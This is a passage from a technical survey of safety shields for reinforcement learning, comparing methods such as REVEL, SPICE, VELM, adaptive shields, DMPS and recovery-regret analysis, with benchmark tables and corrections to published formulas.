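This improvement takes a lot of computing. On the eight tasks other than the pendulum and cruise control, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time on new shields. Noisy-road-2d took more than seven hours, compared with about 16 minutes for the network updates alone. The pendulum and cruise control needed much less computing because their safety requirements are simple to verify. Six tasks gained nothing from the updates, so it makes sense to train with a static shield first and update it only if it keeps overriding the network.

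### Objections from the reviewers

Two of the four reviewers who assessed the work of Anderson and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, noted that the submission did not report how much computation the method required. After Anderson and colleagues responded, one still wanted a direct comparison with a static shield. The times in the table above partly provide this comparison, since a static shield avoids nearly all of the shield updates.

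One reviewer worried that the lift step could make the policy unsafe, because imitation learning never reproduces a program exactly. The monitor addresses this concern, and the reviewer withdrew it after the discussion. Another asked whether a large enough penalty for unsafe states would do the same job as a shield. The DDPG results in the table suggest not, since that baseline already penalized violations.

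The criticism of the worst-case model is harder to answer. Two reviewers asked whether it is realistic to assume such a model, and what to do in an unknown environment. REVEL has no remedy for this, but Anderson's next system, SPICE, learns a model from data, as do Wang and Zhu in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*. A related doubt was that the program might need a very large number of linear pieces for systems with many state variables. Anderson acknowledges that REVEL is difficult to apply to complex environments.

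A reviewer also asked how often the network acts instead of the fallback program. The answer would show whether the updated shields give the network more freedom, and it would provide a value for ζ in the regret bound. Anderson's later account of the experiments doesn't report this frequency.

The same reviewer wrote that the static shield had completely outperformed REVEL on mountain-car, but Anderson reports a substantial advantage for REVEL. The reviewer may have misread the graphs, which plot cost, so lower curves are better. Another reviewer had asked for axis labels. The figures may also have changed after the review.

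### A later comparison

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) ran REVEL again while testing a shield with a built-in planner. They ran REVEL only on five tasks without moving obstacles, because a worst-case model for the other tasks would have been hard to write. The table compares REVEL with ordinary model predictive shielding, which simulates a fixed fallback program. Higher returns are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over five seeds.

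| Task | Return, REVEL | Return, model predictive shielding | Interventions per episode, REVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | −41.6 ± 52.7 | 8.6 ± 47.9 | 4.0 |
| obstacle2 | 9.3 ± 21.1 | −1.8 ± 3.2 | 33.8 |
| mountain-car | 11.4 ± 34.1 | 85.1 ± 1.8 | 4.0 |
| road | 9.7 ± 16.4 | 22.7 ± 0.0 | 0.8 |
| road-2d | 11.2 ± 16.5 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 0.0 |

Model predictive shielding needed no interventions in any of these tests. It scored lower than REVEL on obstacle2, although Banerjee and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed REVEL. With five seeds and such a wide spread, only the gap on mountain-car is clearly too large to be chance, at almost five times its standard error.

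REVEL's mountain-car result probably averages successful and failed runs. The car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, minus a penalty for using the engine. One seed with a return of about 80 and four with returns slightly below zero would produce both the average of 11.4 and the reported spread.

Several differences between the studies could explain why REVEL did so much worse than in its own paper. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the original reward functions with standard ones. They also allowed 999 steps per mountain-car episode, while Anderson and colleagues had allowed 200. They built their own shields on TD3, a refinement of DDPG, while REVEL's code builds on DDPG itself. The learning algorithm can't be the whole explanation, since TD3 without a shield scored −30.0 on mountain-car.

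The road-2d result suggests that the problem lay in learning and not in the shield's interventions. The shield never intervened there in the final tests, yet REVEL's return was less than half the other method's, so the network itself must have been worse. The lift step is one possible cause. As Anderson writes the algorithm, every cycle begins with a network that imitates the latest program, which discards anything the previous network had learned that the program could not express. Neither study tests this explanation.

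The intervention counts also allow a rough answer to the reviewer's question. Episodes in obstacle2 lasted at most 200 steps, so 33.8 interventions per episode are at least about 17% of steps. Even the final shield overruled the network often in that task, so the term with ζ in the regret bound would not be small.

### Certifying the learned policy itself

REVEL verifies a box of parameters for a small program. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does the same for a neural network that is already safe on one task and has to learn another without losing that safety. It builds on *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025), which computes the largest region of parameters around a trained model for which it can certify a given property.

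The engineer labels every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. SafeAdapt then propagates intervals through the network to find a box of weights within which the network never prefers a labeled action. While the network learns the new task, the method moves any weight that leaves the box back to the edge. The final network needs no monitor on the original task. In two grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt preserved safety, but a method that only penalized changes to important weights did not.

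The certificate is weaker than REVEL's in some respects. It covers only the network's preferred action, so random exploration can still be unsafe. The labels account for only one step ahead, so they would allow the train from the first section to accelerate with 120 m left unless the engineer also counted unrecoverable states as unsafe. SafeAdapt stays in the box around the original network, whereas REVEL draws a new box at every step. The intervals become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box and leaves less room to learn.

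*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) avoids a permanent shield by learning a decision tree, which is much easier to verify than a network. The verifier follows boxes of reachable states through the tree until one leaves the safe set. It then traces this box back to earlier states, and half of the next training episodes start there, so that training covers the situations in which the proof failed.

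On a version of mountain-car that required reaching the goal within 200 steps, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every starting state. Without the traced-back states, the same loop produced such a proof in 46 runs. Balancing a pole on a cart was harder. The average number of steps with a proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no run reached the full 200, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average return also fell from 496 to 423.

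König and colleagues also show that high returns can't replace a proof. One tree with a nearly perfect average return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing such a failure.

A tree with a complete proof can run without a monitor for as many steps as the proof covers. Earlier trees have no such protection, and VESPA deliberately starts them near states where they fail, so its training should be done in a simulator. REVEL can in principle train on a real machine if someone has written a sound worst-case model of it.

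## Exploring safely when the model must be learned

REVEL needs a worst-case model before training starts, but for many machines nobody can write one. The methods in this section estimate a model from recorded transitions and build the shield from it. The guarantee then depends on the real next state lying in the set the learned model predicts, which nobody can fully check.

### How small errors add up

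Suppose the real next state falls outside the predicted set with probability at most δ at every step, regardless of what happened before. Then the predictions over n steps are all correct with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.

| Error probability per step | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.998% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

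Actual safety may be much better, because a wrong prediction often does no harm. But a model that is wrong once in a thousand steps provides only a weak safety guarantee for a long episode and none for a whole training run.

The risk from misestimating a constant doesn't grow with the number of steps. If a train's true braking rate never changes, an estimated lower limit on it is correct either at every future step or at none. A 1% chance that the limit is too high is therefore a 1% risk for the entire run.

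A learned model also needs data, and collecting that data can be dangerous. The methods below differ most in what protects the system before the model is reliable.

### SPICE: planning backward from the safety requirement

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, which starts without a model of the environment. In the first epoch (one round of collecting data and training), a randomly initialized network runs in the real environment for ten episodes with no shield. SPICE then fits a model to the recorded transitions and trains the network on 70 episodes simulated with that model. From the second epoch onward, a shield checks every action in the real environment, and SPICE refits the model after every ten real episodes.

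To check an action, the shield first replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current state and the proposed action:

s′ = As + Ba + c + Δ.

Each component of Δ may take any value between −ε and ε, to allow for errors. The shield then looks for a sequence of H actions that keeps the next H states safe under this approximation.

It does this with weakest preconditions, an idea from program verification. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. For example, if a program adds 1 to x, the weakest precondition for a positive result is x > −1. In SPICE, the program is one step of the linear model. The shield starts by requiring that all H future states be safe. It rewrites the last state in terms of the previous state and action, sets Δ to its worst value, and repeats this until only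 the current state and the H actions remain. This produces a list of linear inequalities that the actions must satisfy.

The shield then solves a quadratic program (an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints) to find the permitted action sequence whose first action is closest to the network's proposal. The system takes only that first action, and the shield plans again at the next step.

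An obstacle makes this harder because the safe space is no longer convex. The space around a box-shaped obstacle consists of four overlapping regions: left, right, above and below. A five-step plan could be in any of the four at each step, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. SPICE requires each plan to stay in one region, so it solves only four quadratic programs. This excludes some safe plans, but the robot can still get around the box by changing regions between plans where they overlap.

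### The speed-limit example

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must keep its speed v at or below 1. The current speed is 0.9, the shield looks two steps ahead, and the model is

v′ = v + 0.1a + ε, with ε between −0.01 and 0.01.

With the worst errors, the speeds after one and two steps must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

These simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. The network proposes a₀ = 1, and the paper gives 0.8 as the corrected action. That is right only if the car cannot brake, meaning a₁ ≥ 0. If it can brake, a₀ = 0.9 and a₁ = −0.1 satisfy both inequalities, and 0.9 is closer to the proposal. The paper also describes the permitted region as a triangle, which suggests that it leaves out negative accelerations.

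If the car could not brake, the shield would accept an action that leaves no safe plan one step later. After accelerating at 0.8, the car's speed may be as high as 0.99. The next two-step plan must then satisfy a₀ + a₁ ≤ −0.1, which is impossible without braking.

This can happen because SPICE only requires a plan to be safe for H steps (H = 5 in the experiments), whereas model predictive shielding requires the plan to end in an invariant. If no plan passes, SPICE switches to a simple, unverified backup controller.

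### What SPICE guarantees

Anderson and colleagues prove that the state after i steps, for i up to H, is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. They assume that a safe plan exists at every step and that the linear approximation encloses the learned model.

To keep the total risk over H steps to at most p, the model's error probability per step may be at most

1 − (1 − p)^(1/H).

The paper gives a different rule, 1 − (1 − p)/exp(H − 1), which doesn't follow from the theorem. For p = 1% and H = 5, the correct limit is 0.2%, but the paper's rule would allow the model to be wrong in 98% of steps. Wang and Zhu repeat the rule with H in place of H − 1. The mistake doesn't affect either paper's theorem, but an engineer who used the rule to set the model's required accuracy would get almost no protection.

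The experiments used the ten REVEL benchmarks with nine random seeds each. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a version of SPICE whose shield was a safety critic, a second neural network that predicts an action's long-term risk. The table shows violations during training for eight of the benchmarks. No method had any violations in the other two, road and noisy-road.

| Task | CPO | Safety critic | SPICE |
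|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| car-racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| mountain-car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| noisy-road-2d | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| obstacle2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| road-2d | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the safety critic, using geometric means. Mountain-car and obstacle account for much of both reductions. Across the other six tasks in the table, CPO had about 2.8 times as many violations as SPICE, and the safety critic had only about 9% more than SPICE. SPICE's returns were close to CPO's in most tasks, so the added safety reduced performance only slightly.

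A system with 1,861 violations in obstacle2 is still not safe by REVEL's standard. The safety critic did better in three tasks. Anderson and colleagues suggest this is because the linear approximation can be poor and the critic learns to predict accidents more than five steps ahead.

Looking only one step ahead gave poor safety in most tasks, as expected, but very long horizons also increased violations in acc, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d. The permitted error Δ enters the calculation at every step, so over a long horizon the worst case becomes so bad that no plan passes the safety check, and the unverified backup controller takes over.

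### VELM: formulas that a verifier can follow

Wang and Zhu aim to cover the whole episode. Their system, VELM, learns the model as a formula instead of a neural network. A symbolic regression tool searches for the expression that best predicts the recorded next states, using only state variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. For a cart-pole, for example, it finds that the pole's angle changes by 0.02 times the angular velocity in each step. With formulas like this, a verifier can calculate reachable states over hundreds of steps, whereas the error bounds on a neural model would soon grow too wide to be useful.

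Because a formula never fits perfectly, VELM adds an error range:

F(s, a) = f(s, a) + [−ε, ε],

with ε large enough to cover every transition observed so far. But the largest error seen so far isn't an upper limit on future errors. Suppose the errors are independent draws from one distribution and ε is exactly the largest of the first 2,000. The chance that at least one of the next 200 errors exceeds it is 200/2,200, or about 9%. The true chance is probably higher, because VELM fitted the formula to the same 2,000 transitions. When a transition does fall outside the range, VELM learns a new model.

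The fallback program has a separate linear rule for each time step of the episode. VELM fits these rules to imitate the network while penalizing any unsafe state that the verifier finds reachable. It increases the weight of this penalty until the verifier finds none. The verifier also produces a set of reachable states for each time step, S₀ through S_H, all of them safe under the learned model.

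The trolley from the previous section, with its disturbance of up to 0.1 m per step and its buffer at 1 m, shows how the shield uses these sets. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the fallback rules move the trolley right by 0.3 m and then by 0.2 m. The reachable sets are then

- S₀: −0.2 to 0.2 m
- S₁: 0 to 0.6 m
- S₂: 0.1 to 0.9 m.

After one step, the trolley is at 0.5 m. If the network proposes moving it by 0.25 m, it will end up between 0.65 and 0.85 m. This range is inside S₂, so the shield accepts the action. A move of 0.4 m could take the trolley as far as 1 m, so the shield would reject it and apply the second fallback rule.

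In general, the shield accepts an action at time t if all predicted next states lie in one of the sets up to S_{t+1}. Otherwise, it finds the latest set that contains the current state and applies the rule for that time step. The system so stays within the verified sets for the whole episode, as long as every real transition falls within the learned range. The proof also requires this search to cover only the sets up to S_t, a condition that the printed algorithm omits. In the example, 0.5 m also lies in S₂, which has no rule because the episode ends there.

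Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks with five seeds each. It had almost no violations after the initial controller ran unshielded, and 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE in total. It also intervened less often than SPICE. The table shows the share of steps in which each shield acted.

| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| ACC | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle | 11% | 70% |
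| Obstacle2 | 26% | 34% |
| Road2D | 3% | 18% |
| CarRacing | 17% | 44% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% |
| CartPoleMove | 16% | 55% |
| CartPoleSwing | 1% | 78% |
| LALO20 | 49% | 79% |

VELM's returns were comparable to those of SAC without a shield in every task except LALO20, a model of a molecular network with seven variables. The starting states in LALO20 lie close to the unsafe region, so the shield had to intervene in about half of all steps. On average, learning the model took 9% of VELM's computing time and building shields took 28%.

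These results are strong, but the tasks suit VELM because they are simulations defined by short formulas, which largely use the same operations that VELM searches through. A real machine with worn gears or slipping wheels may not follow such a formula, and a poor fit would lead to a large ε and a conservative shield.

### Adaptive shields that loosen with measurements

Neither SPICE nor VELM protects the first episodes, because neither has a model at that point. An engineer who knows the form of the physical equations but not the exact parameter values can do better by starting with pessimistic values and correcting them during operation.

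The simplest approach is to use a list of candidate models, as in Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method, described earlier. This protects the system from the first step onward, but only if the list contains an accurate model. If the candidate braking rates for the train are 2 and 1.5 m/s² but the true rate is 1.2 m/s², both candidates overestimate how hard the train can brake.

Feng and colleagues replace the list with bounds that can take any value. In one of their train models, the actual acceleration depends on the commanded acceleration u through

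a = θu + φ,

where θ and φ are unknown constants. The engineer proves the shield safe once, with symbols for the lower bound on θ and the upper bounds on θ and φ. The proof then holds for any correct bounds, so the shield can insert better ones during operation without a new proof. The engineer also has to show that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. For the train, this is clear because a higher guaranteed braking rate only shortens the stopping distance.

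Suppose φ is zero, the train brakes at u = −2 m/s², and the initial lower bound on θ is 0.75. The guaranteed braking rate is then 1.5 m/s², so the shield allows 133.3 m for stopping from 20 m/s. The train now measures its deceleration 100 times during full braking. The average is 2 m/s², and each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 m/s². If the new bound may be wrong with a probability of one in a million, the shield must subtract

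4.75 · σ/√100 ≈ 0.24 m/s²

from the average. The guaranteed rate rises to 1.76 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 113 m.

Each such update uses up part of a safety budget, which is the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts. Once the budget is gone, the bounds stop improving, but the system can keep operating safely with the ones it has. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run, however long, is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The length of the run doesn't matter because the budget covers the risk of error in bounds on constants, and a correct bound on a constant stays correct. If rain starts after the measurements, however, θ changes and the guarantee no longer holds.

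The shield must not choose measurements based on how favourable their values are. Suppose each measurement gives a bound that is wrong with probability 1%. If the shield took 100 measurements and kept the most favourable bound, it would be wrong with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The component that selects and weights measurements therefore has no access to their values. It also may not use the same measurement in two control cycles, because earlier measurements influence where the system goes next and thus which data it collects.

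The method also handles unknowns that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a track. If the acceleration due to the slope changes by at most k per metre, the shield can use a measurement taken 50 m away to bound the value at the current position by adding 50k. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but means including more distant ones. A poor choice of weights or budget allocation makes the shield more conservative but not less safe, so a neural network can learn to make these choices. In the experiments, the network performed as well as the best of several hand-written rules and used larger batches where sensors were noisy and slopes changed slowly.

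The next table compares the adaptive shield with a fixed one that never updates its bounds. Versatile Train appears twice, with different slopes and noise levels.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 |
| Versatile Train, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 |
| Versatile Train, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 |
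| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 |

Neither shield allowed any crash during training or testing. The benefit of measurements is clearest in the river task, where a robot has to find and cross a bridge at night and can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. The robot never learns to cross with a fixed shield, but with the adaptive shield it learns to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it finds the bridge. In the ACAS X task, an aircraft has to use measurements to work out whether an intruder is also trying to avoid a collision, and can then often do without a drastic manoeuvre.

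In all the tasks except Sisyphean Train, the allowed risk was 10⁻⁷ per episode, which adds up to at most 0.1% over 10,000 episodes. The shield increased training time by at most 15%. The main burden falls on the engineer, who has to write the parametric model, prove it safe and state the noise distribution correctly.

### Recovery under a Gaussian process model

Model predictive shielding simulates a recovery before each action, and the simulation normally needs a known model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* uses a learned one. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from samples and gives each prediction a standard deviation that is larger where data are sparse. The shield predicts the system's states for one step under the network and then up to N steps under the fallback program, and draws an ellipsoid around the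 likely states at each step. It accepts the network's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in a known invariant.

The method assumes that the engineer already has a linear fallback program and an invariant for it, which is a strong assumption when the dynamics are unknown. The tool that computes the invariants uses equations of motion, and for the most complex task the experimenters derived the fallback program from the simulator. The Gaussian process extends the safe region beyond the known invariant, much as simulation does in ordinary model predictive shielding, but the method still needs a model near the equilibrium.

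The tolerances for each step add up, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ per step makes a 200-step episode safe with a probability of at least 98% and a 1,000-step episode safe with a probability of at least 90%. (The paper's results table gives the tolerance as 10⁻⁵, but its bounds match 10⁻⁴.) Tolerances that shrink over time can cover an unlimited run, but they make the shield more conservative. One schedule in the paper divides a total risk of 1% among the steps, leaving only about one part in a billion for step 1,000.

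These figures depend on three assumptions: the dynamics are smooth, the model's error bounds are correct, and the predicted states are close to normally distributed. In the obstacle tasks, the paper's tests reject a normal distribution at every step from the 12th on. The deviations are small, and tests with 5,000 samples detect even harmless ones. But whether a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is met depends on the far tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

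The ellipsoids are also too small for the claim in the proof. The method extends them to 3.72 standard deviations, the point that a single normal variable exceeds with a probability of 10⁻⁴. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size fails to contain the true state with a probability of about 0.8%, nearly 80 times the tolerance. It would have to extend to 4.85 standard deviations to meet the tolerance. The smaller size is enough for one straight boundary at one time step, but a real check covers several boundaries over many steps.

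In practice, the trained system was safe in all ten tasks, with five runs of each. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data. Returns were mostly competitive with those of model predictive shielding, which had the exact dynamics. One exception was a task in which a cart-pole had to move at a target speed, where the system scored 30.7, compared with 65.1 for the version of model predictive shielding with a built-in planner.

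The hardest task was Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables that earns one point per step for not falling and more for moving forward. The known invariant was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the network never acted. The return was exactly 1,000 over 1,000 steps, so the robot stayed upright but made no progress. The method is also far too slow to balance a real pole. The paper reports 1.65 seconds to select an action for the cart-pole with a 20-step recovery and 1,000 data points.

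### Learning the fallback as well

*RECREG* learns its fallback instead of requiring a fallback program in advance. It trains two policies at once, one that maximizes reward and one that minimizes the probability of ever violating the requirement, and uses the second as the fallback. The shield allows an action if the fallback's risk afterward would be below the limit for that step, and the limits for all steps add up to at most the total risk that the engineer accepts. The requirement can involve past events, which *RECREG* tracks with an automaton, as shields for finite models do.

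The guarantee depends on what the engineer knows:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the shield can calculate every risk exactly, and training is safe from the start.
- If they are unknown, it can estimate them from data and calculate the risk over a limited number of steps. The guarantee is then statistical.
- Without any model, it learns the risks directly from experience. The theory then guarantees only that the estimates converge to the right values in the end.

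The last option gives up most of what a verified fallback provides, because both the fallback and the estimate of its risk are unreliable early in training. In small finite environments, the experiments agreed with the theory. A version for larger problems, built on the learned world model DreamerV3, reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it earned good returns.

### Ranges instead of estimated probabilities

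For finite models, the unknowns are the transition probabilities. To build a robust shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use data from earlier runs or a simulator to calculate a range for each probability that matters for safety. The shield then assumes the worst values within these ranges. If all the true probabilities lie in their ranges, the risk of a violation stays below the engineer's limit during training and afterward.

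Suppose a robot slipped in 100 of 1,000 recorded attempts to cross a tile, and each slip counts as a violation. The estimated risk is 10%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of about 3.8% to 16.2% at 99.9% confidence. If the limit for the run is 12%, a shield that relied on the estimate would allow the crossing, while a robust shield would block it. With 100,000 attempts and the same share of slips, the range narrows to between 9.4% and 10.6%, and the robust shield would also allow the crossing.

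Each range needs higher confidence when the model has many transitions, because one wrong range can break the guarantee. With 1,000 unknown probabilities, each range must hold with 99.999% confidence for all of them to hold at once with 99% confidence. The range after 1,000 attempts then widens to between 2.2% and 17.8%.

As the theory predicts, shields based on probability ranges stayed within the limit in the experiments, and returns improved with more samples. Shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact sometimes exceeded the limit. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the collection of the original data. Without a simulator or earlier recordings, that data has to come from trying risky actions many times without a shield.

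### From the first episode to the last

No method can protect the first episode of a completely unknown system, since any action might be dangerous. Methods that do protect the first episode rely on something the engineer supplied in advance, such as a parametric model, a list of candidates or earlier data. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this gap in SPICE and suggest starting with a conservative model and refining it, which is close to what Feng and colleagues later did.

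| Method | Supplied in advance | First episode | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | nothing about the dynamics | no protection | safe for five steps at a time if the model is accurate and a safe plan exists | same as during learning |
| VELM | operations that may occur in the formulas | no protection | safe for a whole episode if every transition stays in the learned range | same as during learning |
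| Candidate models (Fulton and Platzer) | a list that contains an accurate model | safe | safe | safe |
| Adaptive shield | parametric model, initial bounds, noise distribution | safe except for the chosen budget | same budget covers the whole run, or each episode if the unknowns change | same bounds remain valid |
| Gaussian process shield | fallback program and its invariant | no guarantee until the model is accurate | risk adds up over steps | same, with a more accurate model |
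| RECREG, known probabilities | exact transition probabilities | risk below the limit | risk below the limit | risk below the limit |
| RECREG, no model | nothing about the dynamics | no guarantee | no guarantee at any given time | risk estimates converge in the limit |
| Robust shield | earlier samples of the transitions | risk below the limit, with the chosen confidence | same | same, and less conservative if rebuilt with more data |

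## Measuring and reducing the cost of a cautious fallback

The Hopper robot stayed upright for 1,000 steps without getting anywhere, because its shield overruled the network every time. Most shields cost less than that, but the cost is hard to see in the usual statistics. A shielded policy can lose return in three ways:

- **The safe set is too small.** The monitor rejects actions that would have been safe, so the system cannot use the states they lead to. The train that a short simulation held to 8 m/s is an example.
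- **The fallback program ignores the task.** It brakes or backs away when another safe action would have made progress.
- **The network explores too little.** The shield turns the system back so often that the training data never include the states with the highest rewards.

In theory, only a safe set that is too small permanently reduces the return. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* considers a shield built on the largest possible safe set, which intervenes only when an action would leave that set. If rewards are bounded, the environment doesn't change and the learning algorithm converges, the shielded policy's return eventually matches that of the best policy that never violates the safety requirement. The fallback's choice of action doesn't affect this limit, because the network can learn to propose that action itself or a better safe one. With a smaller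 safe set, the same reasoning applies, but the limit is the best return available inside that set.

Real training stops long before any such limit, so poor fallback actions and poor exploration can still cost a lot.

### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues introduce recovery regret to measure the loss from the fallback's actions. Let V\*(s) be the highest return achievable from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Let I(s) be 1 if the shield intervenes in s and 0 otherwise. The recovery regret of the fallback program g is

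RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, g(s))) ].

The average is over the states that the shielded policy visits. A visit at step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a robot starts in state A, in front of an obstacle, and its goal is state B on the other side. It receives a reward of 1 per step in B and nothing in A. From A, it can wait or take a detour that reaches B in one step. Driving straight on would cause a crash. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards in B add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so V\*(A) = 0.9 · 10 = 9. If the robot waits one step and then takes the detour, its return is 0.9 · 9 = 8.1, so each wait has a regret of 0.9.

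| Network's proposal in A | Fallback's action in A | Interventions | Recovery regret | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight on | wait | every step | 0.9 | 0 |
| straight on | detour | one | 0 | 9 |
| wait | not needed | none | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot stays in A forever and loses the whole return of 9. Dividing the recovery regret by 1 − γ gives this loss. The total loss of any policy is the discounted sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the actions it takes. Recovery regret accounts for the steps where the fallback acts, and the rest of the loss comes from the network's own actions.

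The last row shows that recovery regret can be zero even when the robot earns no reward. A penalty for interventions may have taught the network to wait, so the shield never acts.

### Why the intervention count misleads

The example also shows why the number of interventions is a poor measure of lost reward: an intervention can leave the reward unchanged, and a policy can lose all of its reward without triggering any interventions.

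In Banerjee and colleagues' obstacle experiment, the forbidden box lies beside the robot's direct route. Neither ordinary model predictive shielding nor the improved version described below intervened in the final tests, but the average return was 8.6 with ordinary shielding and 32.7 with the improved version. The standard deviation for ordinary shielding was 47.9 over five seeds, which is consistent with four runs returning about 33 and one returning about −87. If so, ordinary shielding didn't lower the return in four runs, but the robot failed to learn the task in the fifth.

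Engineers therefore need a separate measurement for each source of loss. In a finite model, they can compute the largest safe set and compare the best return inside it with the best return that the shield permits. For a larger system, they can collect rejected actions and search offline for any safe continuation, whether or not the fallback program would choose it. Each continuation they find shows that the monitor rejected a safe action, though the rejection lowers the return only if that action would have earned more.

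Recovery regret is harder to measure because V\* is unknown for any realistic task. A practical way to estimate it is to use recorded states in which the shield intervened. From each state, a simulator runs the fallback's action and, separately, the best safe alternative that a slow planner can find, then follows the same policy in both runs. The average difference in return is an estimate of how much a better recovery would have gained.

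To test whether poor exploration is holding back learning, engineers can start some simulated training episodes beyond the point where the shield usually turns the system back. If the network then learns the task, the safe set was large enough and exploration was the problem. They should also check each seed separately, since an average can hide a single failed run.

### A planner in place of the fallback program

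Bastani designed model predictive shielding to be safe and accepted that it might perform poorly. Banerjee and colleagues' dynamic model predictive shielding, or DMPS, keeps its monitor and changes what happens after a rejection:

1. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states and earns as much as possible.
2. The system takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step, the monitor tests the network's proposal again.
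3. If the planner finds no plan, the fallback program acts.

The safety proof still holds because planned and fallback actions both lead to recoverable states. The fallback program still determines which states count as recoverable, but it rarely has to control the agent.

The planner looks only n steps ahead, so it needs some way to judge where a plan ends. It uses the network's own estimate Q of long-term return and maximizes

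R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

In one illustration, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and the rewards within the planning horizon are about equal. A puddle on the right lowers the reward, but it lies beyond that horizon. The planner still chooses the left because Q is lower on the right.

The network also learns from the planner. After each rejection, DMPS records the proposed action with a large penalty and the executed action with its true reward. The stored data therefore include a way around the obstacle, whereas ordinary model predictive shielding mostly records the robot stopping in front of it.

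### A bound of order γⁿ

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the regret of a planned action a is at most

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + εₘ.

B is the largest error of Q in any state the system could reach in n steps. The factor of 2 arises because Q may overestimate the value of the chosen plan's final state and underestimate that of the best plan's. The term εₘ is the planner's own shortfall after m samples, and it must approach zero as m grows.

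Recovery regret is then of order γⁿ if rewards are bounded, Q is continuous, and the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded. If Q is within ε of Q\* everywhere, the order improves to εγⁿ. For an unbounded state space, the proof relies on limits on how far one step can move the system and how fast Q and Q\* can change, and the order becomes nγⁿ.

The exponential bound tightens slowly with the horizon when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a horizon of 5 steps lowers γⁿ only to 0.95. Lowering it to 0.5 takes 69 steps, and with ten options per step there are 10⁶⁹ plans of that length. In practice, a more accurate Q helps far more than a longer horizon.

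The proof also compares the planner's choice with the best possible plan, although the planner may use only recoverable states. It is therefore valid only if V\* means the best return among policies that stay in those states. Suppose the detour from A to B passes through a moving gap, where the robot is safe if it keeps going but would be hit if it braked. The fallback program cannot recover from inside the gap, so the planner never enters it, and the robot waits in A no matter how far ahead the planner searches. DMPS thus addresses poor fallback actions and poor exploration, but it does not enlarge a safe set that is too small.

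### Results on 13 benchmarks

Five of the benchmarks have no moving obstacles, and REVEL's re-run used the same five. In the other eight, a robot must pass obstacles that move in circles or get through rotating walls with a small opening. Single-gate has one wall around the goal and double-gates has two. Double-gates+ has thicker walls, which leave less time to pass. Each task comes in two versions, one with a double integrator, which can accelerate in any direction, and one with a differential drive, which steers with two wheels. Training lasted 200,000 steps, with up to 500 steps per episode and five seeds per task. MPS is ordinary model predictive shielding.

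| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, DMPS | Interventions per episode, MPS | Return, DMPS | Return, MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dynamic-obs | double integrator | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 |
| single-gate | double integrator | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
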